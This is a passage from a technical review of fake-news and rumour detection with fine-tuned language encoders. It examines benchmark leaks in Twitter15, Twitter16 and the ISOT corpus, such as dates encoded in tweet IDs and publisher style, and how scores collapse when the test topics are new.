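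The plain method classifies from the CLS vector alone. FakeBERT applies filters to the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so a revealing phrase can affect the classification directly even if the CLS vector has not captured it. But BERT's layers already combine information from neighbouring tokens, and fine-tuning already adjusts the CLS vector to the task, so the filters may add little. Testing this requires training the same encoder with and without the extra layers on the same data. Pelrine and colleagues found in 2021 that plain fine-tuned encoders often did as well as more elaborate systems, and a later study re-tested FakeBERT's design (both discussed below).

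### Why the recipe spread

Encoders displaced features such as exclamation-mark counts and sentiment scores because fine-tuning spared researchers the work of inventing them, and because many such features had performed poorly, as Khan and colleagues' results show. Naive Bayes and the SVM also needed no feature design when they used word counts, so encoders displaced them by being more accurate, with a lead of two to twelve points.

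The free model weights mattered more, and Bang and colleagues also attribute the common use of these models to their public release. A team could run BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with nearly the same code and publish a comparison that other teams could repeat. This makes the models convenient baselines, whether or not the method detects falsehood.

Fine-tuning took less computation than pretraining but more than training a linear model. Khan and colleagues used one mid-range graphics processor through Google's Colab service. An epoch on the combined corpus took 67 minutes for RoBERTa, 52 for BERT and 36 for DistilBERT, so ten epochs of RoBERTa would take about eleven hours. The organisers of the Constraint task trained all their linear and tree-based baselines in about a minute without a graphics processor, though on a much smaller dataset. Khan and colleagues therefore still suggest Naive Bayes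 for a small website that has plenty of labelled articles but no suitable hardware.

RoBERTa achieved impressive results with few labels, needing only 500 articles to pass 90 per cent on one dataset and 64 posts to reach 89 per cent on another. Pretraining reduces the number of examples a network needs, because it no longer has to learn the language from them. But to learn from so few, a classifier must also have classes that are easy to tell apart, and few people would expect that of truth and falsehood in general. Results on Bang and colleagues' second collection of tweets suggest that, at least in the contest data, the classifiers had learned some difference other than the one between truth and falsehood.

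A text-only classifier can work as soon as a story appears. Some rival methods of the time used readers' comments, the profiles of the people sharing a story, or the pattern in which it spread. This information does not exist in the first minutes, and collecting it requires access to a platform's data. Khan and colleagues similarly left out LIAR's information about the speaker because, they said, it would not always be available in practice. The advantage is real, but the comparisons of these years did not test it. The Constraint dataset includes only fakes that somebody had already checked, and neither Khan and colleagues nor the organisers of the contest trained on older texts and tested on newer ones.

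### The method in 2026

Fine-tuned encoders are still used for the same task on much the same data, and not only as the baseline for MANTIS. In another paper from October 2026, Arif and colleagues compare seven pretrained models on 6,420 posts about COVID-19, with the same numbers of real and fake posts as the training part of the Constraint dataset. BERT scored 95.3 per cent and DistilBERT 95.2. GPT-2, a generative model from 2019 that they fine-tuned in the same way, scored highest at 96.3. Its lead over BERT is about 13 posts on a test set of roughly 1,280.

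These results are weak evidence about the models. BERT, ALBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet have identical scores to four decimal places on all four measures. Arif and colleagues suggest that a small, balanced dataset and similar settings may explain this, but four different networks would rarely make exactly the same number of each kind of error, and a mistake in the evaluation seems more likely. Instead of a linear baseline, the comparison uses two accuracies from earlier papers, 79 and 61 per cent, one of which comes from a study of fake Twitter followers. The organisers' SVM had scored 93 per cent on the full dataset six years earlier, so 96 per cent is a smaller advance than those two figures suggest.

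Researchers in other fields also use these classifiers to measure fake news. In *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, Rawa and Sienkiewicz (2026) studied whether false news increases when people face more information than they can process. Earlier studies had relied on surveys, but they used 1.26 million posts from 40 Reddit communities about the pandemic. They estimated overload from how the posts were spread over topics, and used a classifier with FakeBERT's design to label each post fake, true or unverified. They trained the classifier on 6,834 labelled rumours from news sites and Twitter.

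On rumours from that same dataset, the classifier had these results.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 737 |
| Unverified | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 324 |
| True | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 375 |

It missed one fake in ten and failed to recognise 39 per cent of the true items. About a third of its "true" verdicts were wrong. Overall, it got 76 per cent of the items right. Rawa and Sienkiewicz consider this good enough because the fake class matters most to their question, and that class has the best scores. But half of the test items were fake, which flatters the precision. The figures imply that the classifier also called 16 per cent of the other items fake. If $f$ is the true share of fakes among the posts and the error rates stay the same, the share that the classifier reports is

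$$m = 0.90 f + 0.16\,(1 - f)$$

The classifier would flag 16 per cent of posts as fake even if none were. If 5 per cent were fake, it would flag about 20 per cent, and more than three-quarters of those would be false alarms. The study's estimates of how much fake news Reddit contained are therefore unreliable. For the first weeks of the pandemic, for instance, the classifier labelled only about a quarter of posts true.

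The correlation with overload is less vulnerable, because the formula only stretches and shifts the true share, which doesn't change how strongly it correlates with something else. If the error rates were constant, the main result would stand. Overload and the share of fakes would still have risen and fallen together across the whole dataset, with mixed results inside individual communities. But the error rates may not have been constant. Over three years the conversation moved from the first outbreaks to vaccines and long COVID, and a classifier more prone to flag some subjects than others would make a change of subject look like a change in truthfulness. Many posts in communities such as CoronavirusMemes also make no factual claim. Rawa and Sienkiewicz justify the move to Reddit by saying that its posts resemble tweets in style and length, but they report no test on hand-labelled Reddit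 posts. Testing the classifier on a few hundred such posts from different months would show whether the error rates had drifted.

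## Twitter15 and Twitter16: rumour labels that can be guessed from a post's number

Twitter15 and Twitter16 are two small collections of tweets that many researchers have used to compare rumour detectors. In this field, a rumour is a claim that spreads before anyone has confirmed it, so it may turn out to be true. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) assembled both datasets in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*. Twitter15 has 1,490 tweets and Twitter16 has 818. Each is divided almost equally among four labels (true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour), so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

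Ma and colleagues started from two older collections of tweets about particular news events. They kept the tweets with many retweets or replies and took the verdict on each event from sites such as Snopes. Each tweet got the label of its event, except that a tweet denying a true or false rumour got the opposite label.

They also collected the thread of retweets and replies below each tweet, which averages 223 posts in Twitter15 and 251 in Twitter16. Specialised systems use these threads because replies often express doubt and false stories may spread along different paths from true ones. Ma and colleagues' method treats each thread as a tree and measures how closely two trees match in users, wording and timing. It reached 75 per cent accuracy on Twitter15 and 73 per cent on Twitter16. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) reports that about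 nine in ten of the posts are retweets, so the threads contain less text than their length suggests.

### Plain encoders against purpose-built systems

Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, tested whether such systems do better than a plain fine-tuned language model. Many papers were still comparing their new systems with SVMs and LSTMs, which are easier to beat. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned the older ELMo and eight transformers: BERT, RoBERTa-large, ALBERT (a BERT whose layers share weights), BERTweet (pretrained on tweets), CT-BERT, DeCLUTR, Funnel Transformer and BERT-Tiny (only 4 million weights). They gave the models only the text of the tweets, did not tune any settings, and averaged most results over five runs.

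Besides Twitter15 and Twitter16, they used PHEME, which contains 6,425 tweets about nine news events, and tweets about articles checked by PolitiFact and GossipCop. They also used WNUT-2020, where the task is to recognise informative tweets about COVID-19. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with the best published result for a rival system in the second column.

| Dataset and labels | Best rival system | BERT | RoBERTa |
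|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, true or false | 82.5 | 89.9 | 93.2 |
| PHEME, rumour or not | 87.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| PHEME, three labels | 66.7 | 81.2 | 87.7 |
| PHEME, four labels | 75.3 | 76.8 | 82.5 |
| PHEME, three labels, unseen event | 51.3 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| PolitiFact | 92.8 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| GossipCop | 85.0 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Twitter15, four labels | 91.0 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
| Twitter16, four labels | 92.4 | 78.2 | 84.8 |
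| Twitter15, true or false | 82.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Twitter16, true or false | 75.9 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| WNUT-2020 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 90.5 |

RoBERTa beat the rival system in seven of the twelve comparisons and BERT did so in six, although many of the rivals also used threads, user profiles or images. Even BERT-Tiny came within a point of the rival on PHEME's true and false tweets. The comparisons are approximate because the rival scores come from the original papers, and Pelrine and colleagues matched the proportions of the earlier splits but not necessarily the tweets in them. Still, leads of ten or twenty points are hard to attribute to this inexact matching.

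The encoders failed when the test tweets were about an event missing from the training data. RoBERTa, trained on four PHEME events and tested on tweets about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, scored 29.0, no better than guessing among three labels. The rival system scored 51.3. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the encoders had overfitted to the topics of the training events.

*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Early Detection of Rumors on Twitter* (2020) describes a system that links tweets, words and users in a graph. It was the best rival on the four-label versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16, beating RoBERTa by eight to nine points. This seemed to show that the additional information helped, but Pelrine and colleagues then found a much simpler way to score highly on these datasets.

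### How a tweet's number encodes its date

Every tweet has a unique number, its ID. In 2010 Twitter introduced a system called Snowflake to generate these numbers on many servers at once. Twitter's *Announcing Snowflake* explains that the IDs had to be roughly sortable by time, because Twitter and most apps used them to put tweets in order.

A Snowflake ID has 64 binary digits. The first is always zero. The next 41 give the time in milliseconds since 4 November 2010, the next ten identify the machine that issued the ID, and the last twelve count the IDs that the machine issued in that millisecond. Dividing the ID by $2^{22}$ and dropping the remainder removes the last 22 digits and leaves the time:

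$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{ID}}{2^{22}} \right\rfloor \text{ milliseconds}$$

Tweet IDs from August 2011 to May 2018 have 18 decimal digits. Raising the third digit by one adds $10^{15}$ to the ID, which corresponds to $10^{15}/2^{22}$ milliseconds, or 2.76 days. The first three digits therefore give a tweet's date to within three days, and the first two to within four weeks.

For example, *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) shows a Twitter15 tweet whose ID begins with 407231. The tweet is about the death of the actor Paul Walker, and the formula dates it to 1 December 2013, the day after he died. All 18-digit IDs beginning with 407 come from 1 to 3 December of that year.

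Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the first two or three digits of each post's ID. It did not use the text, author or thread. Its macro-F1 scores appear below with those of the other systems.

| Input and model | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 |
| First two digits of the ID, random forest | 72.1 | 86.0 |
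| First three digits of the ID, random forest | 80.1 | 90.8 |
| Text, BERT | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Text, RoBERTa | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Text and users, graph system | 91.0 | 92.4 |

On Twitter16, three digits beat all nine language models and came within two points of the graph system. On Twitter15, they beat BERT.

### Why the date predicts the label

One reason is that most tweets about a story appear within a few days of each other, and nearly all of them have the same label. If most of the training tweets from a three-day window repeat one false story, the random forest can label any other tweet from that window "false" and will usually be right.

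The other reason is that the labels come from different collections. Wu and Hooi (2022) explain in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* that the makers merged several sources and added stories from verified news accounts to balance the labels. These sources cover different periods. In Twitter15, two digits of the post's ID are enough to identify non-rumours with an F1 of 99.4. In Twitter16, Mu and colleagues found that the true and false tweets do not overlap in time.

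An encoder does not receive the ID, so Pelrine and colleagues' result does not prove that BERT relies on dates. But a tweet's words also indicate its approximate date. For instance, no true rumour in either dataset mentions "Clinton" or "Trump", while 39 unverified rumours in Twitter16 mention Trump. The word "steve" almost guarantees the label "false" in Twitter16, because the dataset contains many copies of one tweet about Steve Jobs's adoption.

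Pelrine and colleagues made a strong case for fine-tuned encoders as baselines, and also showed that one of the benchmarks used to rank them was flawed. RoBERTa's twenty-point lead on the true and false tweets of Twitter16 is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise falsehood. The graph system's lead on the four-label version is no better evidence that threads and user data help. The advice to compare new systems with a fine-tuned encoder remains sound, but even a fair comparison only shows which system better predicts that dataset's labels.

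They ran the same test on other datasets. Predicting labels from three digits of the post's number scored 76.2 on PolitiFact and 66.2 on GossipCop, where guessing would score 50. It scored 43.5 on PHEME, where guessing would score 27, and did no better than guessing on WNUT-2020.

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, later extended the test to many more datasets and described the problem in Twitter15 and Twitter16 as "extreme". The 40 most frequent words in each dataset also predicted its labels unrealistically well. They prompted GPT-4 for verdicts without training it on these tweets, so it could not learn such cues from labelled examples. It scored 66.5 on Twitter15 and 55.8 on Twitter16, while predictions based on the date alone scored above 80.

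### When the test events are new

Wu and Hooi traced the problem to the way researchers collect such data. They choose a story that a fact-checker has judged, search Twitter for its keywords, and give the resulting tweets the story's label. Twitter15 has 298 events and Twitter16 has 182, but more than 70 per cent of the tweets belong to events that each have more than five tweets with shared keywords. The largest event in Twitter15 is Paul Walker's death, with 80 tweets. All are labelled true, and 78 contain his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in the training data and some in the test data, so a classifier can label most of the test tweets about his death correctly just by associating his name with "true".

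This way of labelling also produces errors. Wu and Hooi found a tweet that was labelled false because Snopes had debunked a photograph of the flight MH17 crash, but the tweet linked to a different, authentic photograph from Reuters. The Steve Jobs tweet also looks mislabelled, since it names his biological father as Abdulfattah Jandali, a Syrian Muslim, which is essentially correct.

Wu and Hooi then divided the data so that no event appeared in both the training and the test sets. They compared eight existing systems, averaging 20 runs of each. Four were encoders or similar language models, and four used threads or user data. On Twitter16, accuracy fell from 73–90 per cent to 29–44 per cent, on Twitter15 from 74–89 to 31–43, and on PHEME from 58–69 to 37–43. It fell for the systems that used threads or user data as well as for the language models. GLAN, which also uses a graph of tweets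 and users, scored 33 per cent on Twitter16, below BERT's 38.

As a remedy, they proposed Publisher Style Aggregation (PSA). For each tweet, PSA gathers the same account's posts in the dataset, combines their word vectors, and uses convolutional filters to extract a description of the account's style. It adds this description to the tweet's representation before classifying the tweet. The version that performed best on Twitter15 and Twitter16 represents each tweet as an average of word counts from the tweet and its comments before adding the style description. The accuracies below are all for unseen events.

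| System | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.0 | 37.9 | 40.9 |
| RoBERTa | 35.3 | 34.8 | 42.3 |
| Bi-GCN (best existing system) | 42.8 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Thread size and duration only | 44.2 | 55.6 | 26.9 |
| PSA (best version) | 61.8 | 64.9 | 46.3 |

PSA also did well when Wu and Hooi trained it on one Twitter dataset and tested it on the other, scoring 64.0 per cent on Twitter16 and 60.8 per cent on Twitter15. They take these results as evidence that PSA learns each account's style and credibility. However, most accounts in Twitter15 post tweets with only one label, and the split by event allows the same account to appear in both training and test data. PSA may therefore be identifying accounts and predicting their usual label. A test on unseen accounts would show how much of the gain comes from this, but Wu and Hooi do not report one. The gain on PHEME, whose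 makers labelled each tweet separately, was only three points.

### What splitting by event or by date repairs

Splitting by event removes the most obvious leak, a story's names and phrases appearing in both the training and test sets, but differences between the merged sources remain, as the fourth row of the table shows. Wu and Hooi gave a random forest only the number of comments and reposts below a tweet and the length of time over which they appeared, and it beat every existing system on both Twitter datasets. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it did little better than guessing. Splitting by event also requires a record of which tweet belongs to which event, which many datasets lack.

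Mu and colleagues split the tweets by date, training BERT on the earliest 70 per cent and testing it on the latest 20 per cent. They used only the tweets labelled true or false in Twitter15 and Twitter16, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 50. On Twitter15, BERT's macro-F1 fell from 87.9 with a random split to 52.9 with the split by date. Logistic regression fell from 85.0 to 56.4, so it did slightly better than BERT on the split by date.

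Near-copies explain only a small part of BERT's high score on the random split. In one run on Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test tweets differed from a training tweet by only a few words, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. But it also classified 102 of the other 114 (89 per cent) correctly. Deleting the near-copies would have left most of BERT's apparent skill intact, because a classifier can recognise a story from a name even when the wording differs.

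In Twitter16, an ordinary split by date is impossible because the true and false tweets come from separate periods. Mu and colleagues instead sorted each class by date and divided it separately, and BERT's score fell from 91.5 to 47.2. Date still predicts the label under this split, so the fall suggests that BERT had relied mainly on the names and phrases of particular stories rather than on the general vocabulary of a period.

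Accuracy also dropped for Bi-GCN, which models the network of replies. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested it on all four labels. Its accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 85 per cent to 49 when it trained on older tweets and tested on newer ones, and to 52 in the reverse direction. Across five datasets and both kinds of split, BERT's accuracy rose and fell closely with the share of words that the training and test tweets had in common.

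Some later studies use stricter tests. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025), for example, merges Twitter15 and Twitter16, sorts the tweets by date and tests on the last 300. But a split by date does not expose every spurious cue, and it barely changes scores on the ISOT corpus of news articles, where the two classes differ in ways that persist over time.

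Pelrine and colleagues proposed keeping the false tweets and replacing the others with genuine tweets from the same days, because genuine tweets are easier to find than false ones. The date would then no longer predict the label, though they warned that keywords such as "steve" might remain a problem.

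## The ISOT corpus: what an accuracy of 99 per cent measures

Fake-news detectors often score above 98 per cent on the ISOT corpus of about 45,000 news articles. *Comparative Analysis of Graph Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports an accuracy of 99.99 per cent for a fine-tuned RoBERTa that received at most 128 tokens of each article. It suggests that the dataset may be too simple or that the model may have overfitted. The model had no evidence to check claims against, so it can hardly have reached this accuracy by checking facts. Verma's *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) therefore audits the corpus to find out what such scores depend on.

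### How the corpus was built

The corpus began as part of a master's thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada, *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity* (Ahmed, 2017). The real articles came from the website of the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones from a dataset on Kaggle, a site for sharing data. The compiler of that dataset had gathered them from websites that PolitiFact considered unreliable. The thesis used 12,600 articles of each kind. The version in general use has 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles, dated from March 2015 to February 2018.

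Cultural Cartography's *corpus_isot_fake_news*, a repackaged copy, describes the sources in the same way and adds that the compilers also used Wikipedia to identify unreliable sites. Neither description mentions checking each article. In practice, each article therefore takes its publisher's label, and an accurate report on a flagged site counts as fake.

Ahmed had already noticed that such data could be too easy. Simple classifiers scored 98 per cent on an early mixture of articles that came from different years and covered a wide range of political topics. Ahmed then narrowed the test to 2,000 articles about the 2016 US election, matched by period, and the best score fell to 92 per cent. The published corpus is much broader than that subset, and linear classifiers reach 99 per cent on it.

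### The subject field, the Reuters tag and the duplicates

Verma used linear classifiers to measure the effect of changing the data, keeping the classifier the same each time. To check the program, Verma also ran it with randomly shuffled labels. The ROC-AUC was 0.497, almost exactly chance, so the high scores come from the data.

Every article in the corpus has a subject field. Its value is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for the Reuters articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east", for the fake ones. No value occurs in both classes, so a classifier that received only this field reached an F1 of 1.000. Any detector that takes the field as input can therefore classify the articles without using their text.

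The text contains a similar giveaway. Reuters reports usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets, and "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles but only 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. Verma deleted these openings and every other mention of the agency.

The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicate texts, of which 6,026 are in the fake class. If nobody removes them before a random split, copies of the same article end up in both the training and test sets. In Verma's test, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4 per cent) also appeared word for word in the training data. This counts only exact copies, so the overlap is probably larger with lightly edited versions included.

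The table shows how logistic regression performed with and without these cues.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, Reuters name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |

With all three leaks removed, the F1 is still 0.9814. The uncleaned text in the second row already leaves out the subject field, so the fall of 1.21 points measures only the effect of the agency's name and the duplicates. Removing the duplicates has little effect because the classifier labels most articles correctly whether or not it has seen them before, which is also why near-copies mattered little in Twitter15.

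### A difference in house style

To test whether a few words still revealed the labels, Verma ranked single words by the weight that logistic regression gave them and removed the strongest from the vocabulary, along with every two-word phrase that contained them. The F1 was 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The information that separates the classes is therefore spread over a very large number of words.

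Many of the most predictive words reflect publishers' habits. "Said" and the names of weekdays point to Reuters, whose reports constantly attribute and date statements. "Video", "watch", "featured image" and "Getty" point to the flagged sites, which embed clips and credit their pictures. None of these words indicates whether a story is true. The list also includes "Obama", "Hillary" and "GOP", so the classifier was using subject matter as well as style.

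The headlines alone show much the same difference. In *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, Iceland (2023) trained twelve classifiers on headlines without the articles. The transformers, which included BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, scored between 98.5 and 99.9 per cent on ISOT. AdaBoost, one of the simpler methods, combines yes-or-no tests on single words. Its first test for ISOT, on the word "video", classified 66 per cent of the training headlines correctly by itself.

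A classifier also needs very few examples to learn the difference. In Verma's tests, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.68 after training on 135 articles, 0.87 after 271 and 0.93 after 543. Training on all 27,177 articles raised it only to 0.98. A small training set can be enough for a genuine task too, if the task is easy. But a model that uses only word counts is more likely to have learned the conventions of one news agency from 543 articles than to have learned fact-checking.

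### DistilBERT and the linear baseline on new topics

An encoder can represent much more than word counts, so its classifications might depend on something better than house style. To test this, Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has six layers and about 66 million weights, on the same cleaned articles. Training ran for two epochs with batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.00002 and texts cut at 256 tokens. The linear baseline was a passive-aggressive classifier, which changes its word weights only when an article falls on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes or too close to it. Verma chose it because it had the best validation score of four linear methods.

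On a random split, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9993 and the linear model 0.9905. Raising DistilBERT's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens barely changed its score. Splitting by date lowered the scores only slightly, to 0.992 for DistilBERT and 0.977 for the linear model.

Verma then split the articles by subject. The training data contained Reuters stories on US politics and fake articles from the three largest subject groups. The test data contained Reuters world news and the fake articles labelled "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". The validation data came from the same subjects as the training data, because a developer preparing for unknown topics would have no labelled examples of them.

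| Measure | Linear, random split | DistilBERT, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on validation data | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| F1 on test data | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1 with 46% fakes in the test | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| F1 at the best possible threshold | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| Average precision | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.871 |
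| ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.259, although its validation score (0.9995 before rounding) was slightly higher than on the random split. A developer who chose a model by its validation score, as is usual, would have picked DistilBERT and had no warning of the drop.

#### What a precision of 0.149 means

DistilBERT found nearly every fake in the new topics, with a recall of 0.9992, but its precision was only 0.149. These figures are enough to work out how many genuine articles it flagged. Of the 11,024 test articles, 11.9 per cent were fake, which makes about 1,312 fakes and 9,712 genuine articles. A recall of 0.9992 means that DistilBERT caught about 1,311 of the fakes. Since these were only 14.9 per cent of everything it flagged, the total number of flagged articles was

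$$\frac{1311}{0.149} \approx 8799$$

Subtracting the 1,311 fakes leaves 7,488 genuine articles, so the share of genuine articles that it flagged was

$$\frac{7488}{9712} \approx 0.77$$

DistilBERT flagged about 77 per cent of the genuine Reuters reports as fake. A program that flagged every article would have had a precision of 0.119, not much lower than DistilBERT's. By the same calculation, the linear model, which had a recall of 0.950 and a precision of 0.701, flagged about 5.5 per cent of the genuine reports. On the random split, it had flagged only 24 of 4,186 genuine articles, or 0.6 per cent.

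#### Lost ranking ability and a badly placed threshold

DistilBERT could still tell the classes apart to some extent, despite its F1 of 0.259. Verma separated three causes of the low score: the test contained fewer fakes, the threshold was in the wrong place, and the model ranked the articles less well.

Fake articles made up 46.1 per cent of the random test set but only 11.9 per cent of the new one, which by itself lowers precision and F1. Verma corrected for this by repeatedly sampling fewer of the genuine articles so that fakes again made up 46.1 per cent. The linear model's F1 then rose from 0.807 to 0.943, recovering most of the loss. DistilBERT's rose to only 0.689, because it still flagged 77 per cent of the genuine articles as fake.

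To see how much the threshold mattered, Verma looked for the one that would have given the highest F1 on the full test set. With it, DistilBERT would have reached 0.802. Many of its false alarms were therefore genuine articles that scored high for "fake", but lower than most fakes, and a higher threshold would have classified them correctly. However, choosing that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, and none are available when a topic first appears.

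Average precision, which needs no threshold, fell from 1.000 to 0.871 for DistilBERT and from 1.000 to 0.948 for the linear model. Average precision usually falls when fakes become rarer, so Verma is wrong to say that the share of fakes does not affect it and to treat the drop as purely a loss of ranking ability. ROC-AUC, which is unaffected by the share of fakes, fell to 0.965 for DistilBERT and 0.987 for the linear model, meaning that they put 3.5 and 1.3 per cent of fake–genuine pairs in the wrong order. Both models therefore lost some ranking ability, DistilBERT more than the linear model, but they still rank the articles well.

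#### How far the result reaches

Verma repeated the DistilBERT experiment with five random starting points and found that the failure was not due to one unlucky run. Average precision on new topics had a mean of 0.861 and varied considerably between runs, but even the best run, at 0.923, was below the linear model's 0.948. The F1 averaged about 0.26, although the validation score was near 1 in every run.

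The comparison depends on which linear model represents simple methods. DistilBERT's best run beat logistic regression, which had an average precision of 0.902 on the new topics. DistilBERT is a small encoder, and Verma tried only one training recipe. RoBERTa, a full-size BERT, or DistilBERT with other settings might do better.

The two models also received slightly different text. Verma stripped everything but letters from the linear model's input but left punctuation and digits in DistilBERT's, reasoning that this could only help DistilBERT. It probably did help on the random split, but it may have hurt on new topics, since punctuation and number formats are also part of a publisher's style and gave DistilBERT more cues that might not carry over.

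Verma concludes that DistilBERT had learned the publishers' style more precisely than the linear model, so its performance dropped more when that style stopped predicting the label. The test only partly supports this, because all its genuine articles were still from Reuters, and a model that recognised Reuters by its style should have passed. More likely, DistilBERT had tied "real" to Reuters coverage of US politics and did not classify reports from elsewhere in the world as real. Verma acknowledges that the subject groups may also differ in which websites the fakes came from and when they were collected, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the drop.

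### Tests on other collections

Verma also trained the models on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on LIAR's short political claims. The ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT, little better than chance. All three were less accurate than labelling every claim real, which would be right 56 per cent of the time.

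The result of this test, which Verma calls decisive, is hard to interpret. The LIAR claims average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so the length and type of text changed along with the source. LIAR is also difficult for classifiers trained on it. The best encoders in Khan and colleagues' comparison reached only 62 per cent. The near-chance results on LIAR show that ISOT training did not teach the models to judge political claims, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would do on other news articles.

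Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Transforming Fake News*, had already run a test using full articles for both training and testing. They trained classifiers on ISOT and tested them on Khan and colleagues' combined corpus, which has nearly equal numbers of real and fake articles.

| Model trained on ISOT | F1 on ISOT | F1 on the combined corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.612 |
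| DistilBERT | 0.989 | 0.655 |
| BERT | 0.989 | 0.702 |

All three lost most of their advantage over guessing, although the type of text had not changed. DistilBERT labelled 55 per cent of the genuine articles in the combined corpus fake, as one would expect of a classifier that had learned to recognise Reuters and label other publishers' articles fake. Even these scores may be too high, because the genuine half of the combined corpus includes some Reuters articles, and Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei do not report removing the agency's name.

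The encoders stayed ahead of logistic regression here, so a more powerful model does not always transfer worse. In the opposite direction, from the combined corpus to ISOT, logistic regression's F1 of 0.737 fell between DistilBERT's 0.750 and BERT's 0.610. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei suspected that opinion pieces were confusing the models, so they filtered them out of the training data with another classifier, which was trained on only 50 articles. This raised DeBERTa's F1 from 0.695 to 0.796 when it was trained on the combined corpus, but lowered it from 0.695 to 0.675 when it was trained on ISOT.

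Iceland argues, based on headlines from five datasets, that simple models transfer better than transformers. After training on ISOT, AdaBoost had an F1 of at least 74.8 on headlines about celebrities and COVID-19, while most of the transformers' scores on unfamiliar datasets were near 50. But about three-quarters of the celebrity headlines and two-thirds of the COVID-19 headlines were true, and Iceland appears to have calculated F1 for the true class. A program that labelled every headline true would then score about 86 on the celebrity headlines and 80 on the COVID-19 headlines. Only a fifth to a quarter of these headlines contained any of the words that AdaBoost had learned from ISOT, so it could only give its default answer for most of them.

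Iceland also used a text generator, Grover, to write new headlines from the bodies of ISOT articles in the style of outlets such as the *Guardian*, and counted all of them as fake. The transformers classified 47 to 60 per cent of these as fake, compared with 89 per cent for the best word-count method. This is weak evidence for the simpler methods, because the test had no true headlines and a classifier biased towards the fake label would therefore do well. Iceland also seems to have included headlines that Grover wrote for genuine Reuters reports.

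### Why training on ISOT cannot separate style from truth

Verma's explanation for all this is that the fault lies in the data. No publisher in ISOT supplies articles of both classes. Every Reuters article has the label "real", and every article from a flagged site has the label "fake". Knowing the publisher therefore settles the label completely, which can be put in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $s$ is the publisher and $y$ the label,

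$$I(s; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid s)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label of a randomly chosen article. With 46.1 per cent fakes it is 0.996 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two labels. $H(y \mid s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the publisher is known. In ISOT it is zero, so the publisher fully determines the label. Among news sites in general, the publisher gives much less information about the label, since reputable outlets make mistakes and unreliable ones also print accurate stories.

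Suppose that everything from Reuters is true and everything from the flagged sites is false. A classifier that checks whether an article is true and one that checks whether it reads like Reuters would both label all 38,826 articles correctly, so no loss function could distinguish between them. The data therefore cannot determine which rule is right, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. More articles from the same publishers would not help, because both rules would label those correctly too.

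If some articles from the flagged sites are accurate, a perfect fact-checker would call them real, and those answers would count as errors on ISOT. The fact-checker would then score lower than the classifier that recognised Reuters, which would still score 100 per cent.

The rule a classifier learns may depend on its encoder's pretrained knowledge as well as on the training loss. If that knowledge made truth easier to detect than style, the classifier might learn to detect truth even if the labels did nothing to favour it. Nothing in the argument rules this out. But style is visible in every sentence, while truth usually depends on facts outside the text, and results on other collections give no evidence that the encoders had learned to detect truth. The argument also applies only to training on ISOT's texts and labels. A system that retrieves evidence, or learns from other data as well,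 has more information to use.

### What pretraining can do with a few counterexamples

Pretrained models resist some spurious cues better than models trained from scratch. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) investigates why, mainly through natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first generally follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words.

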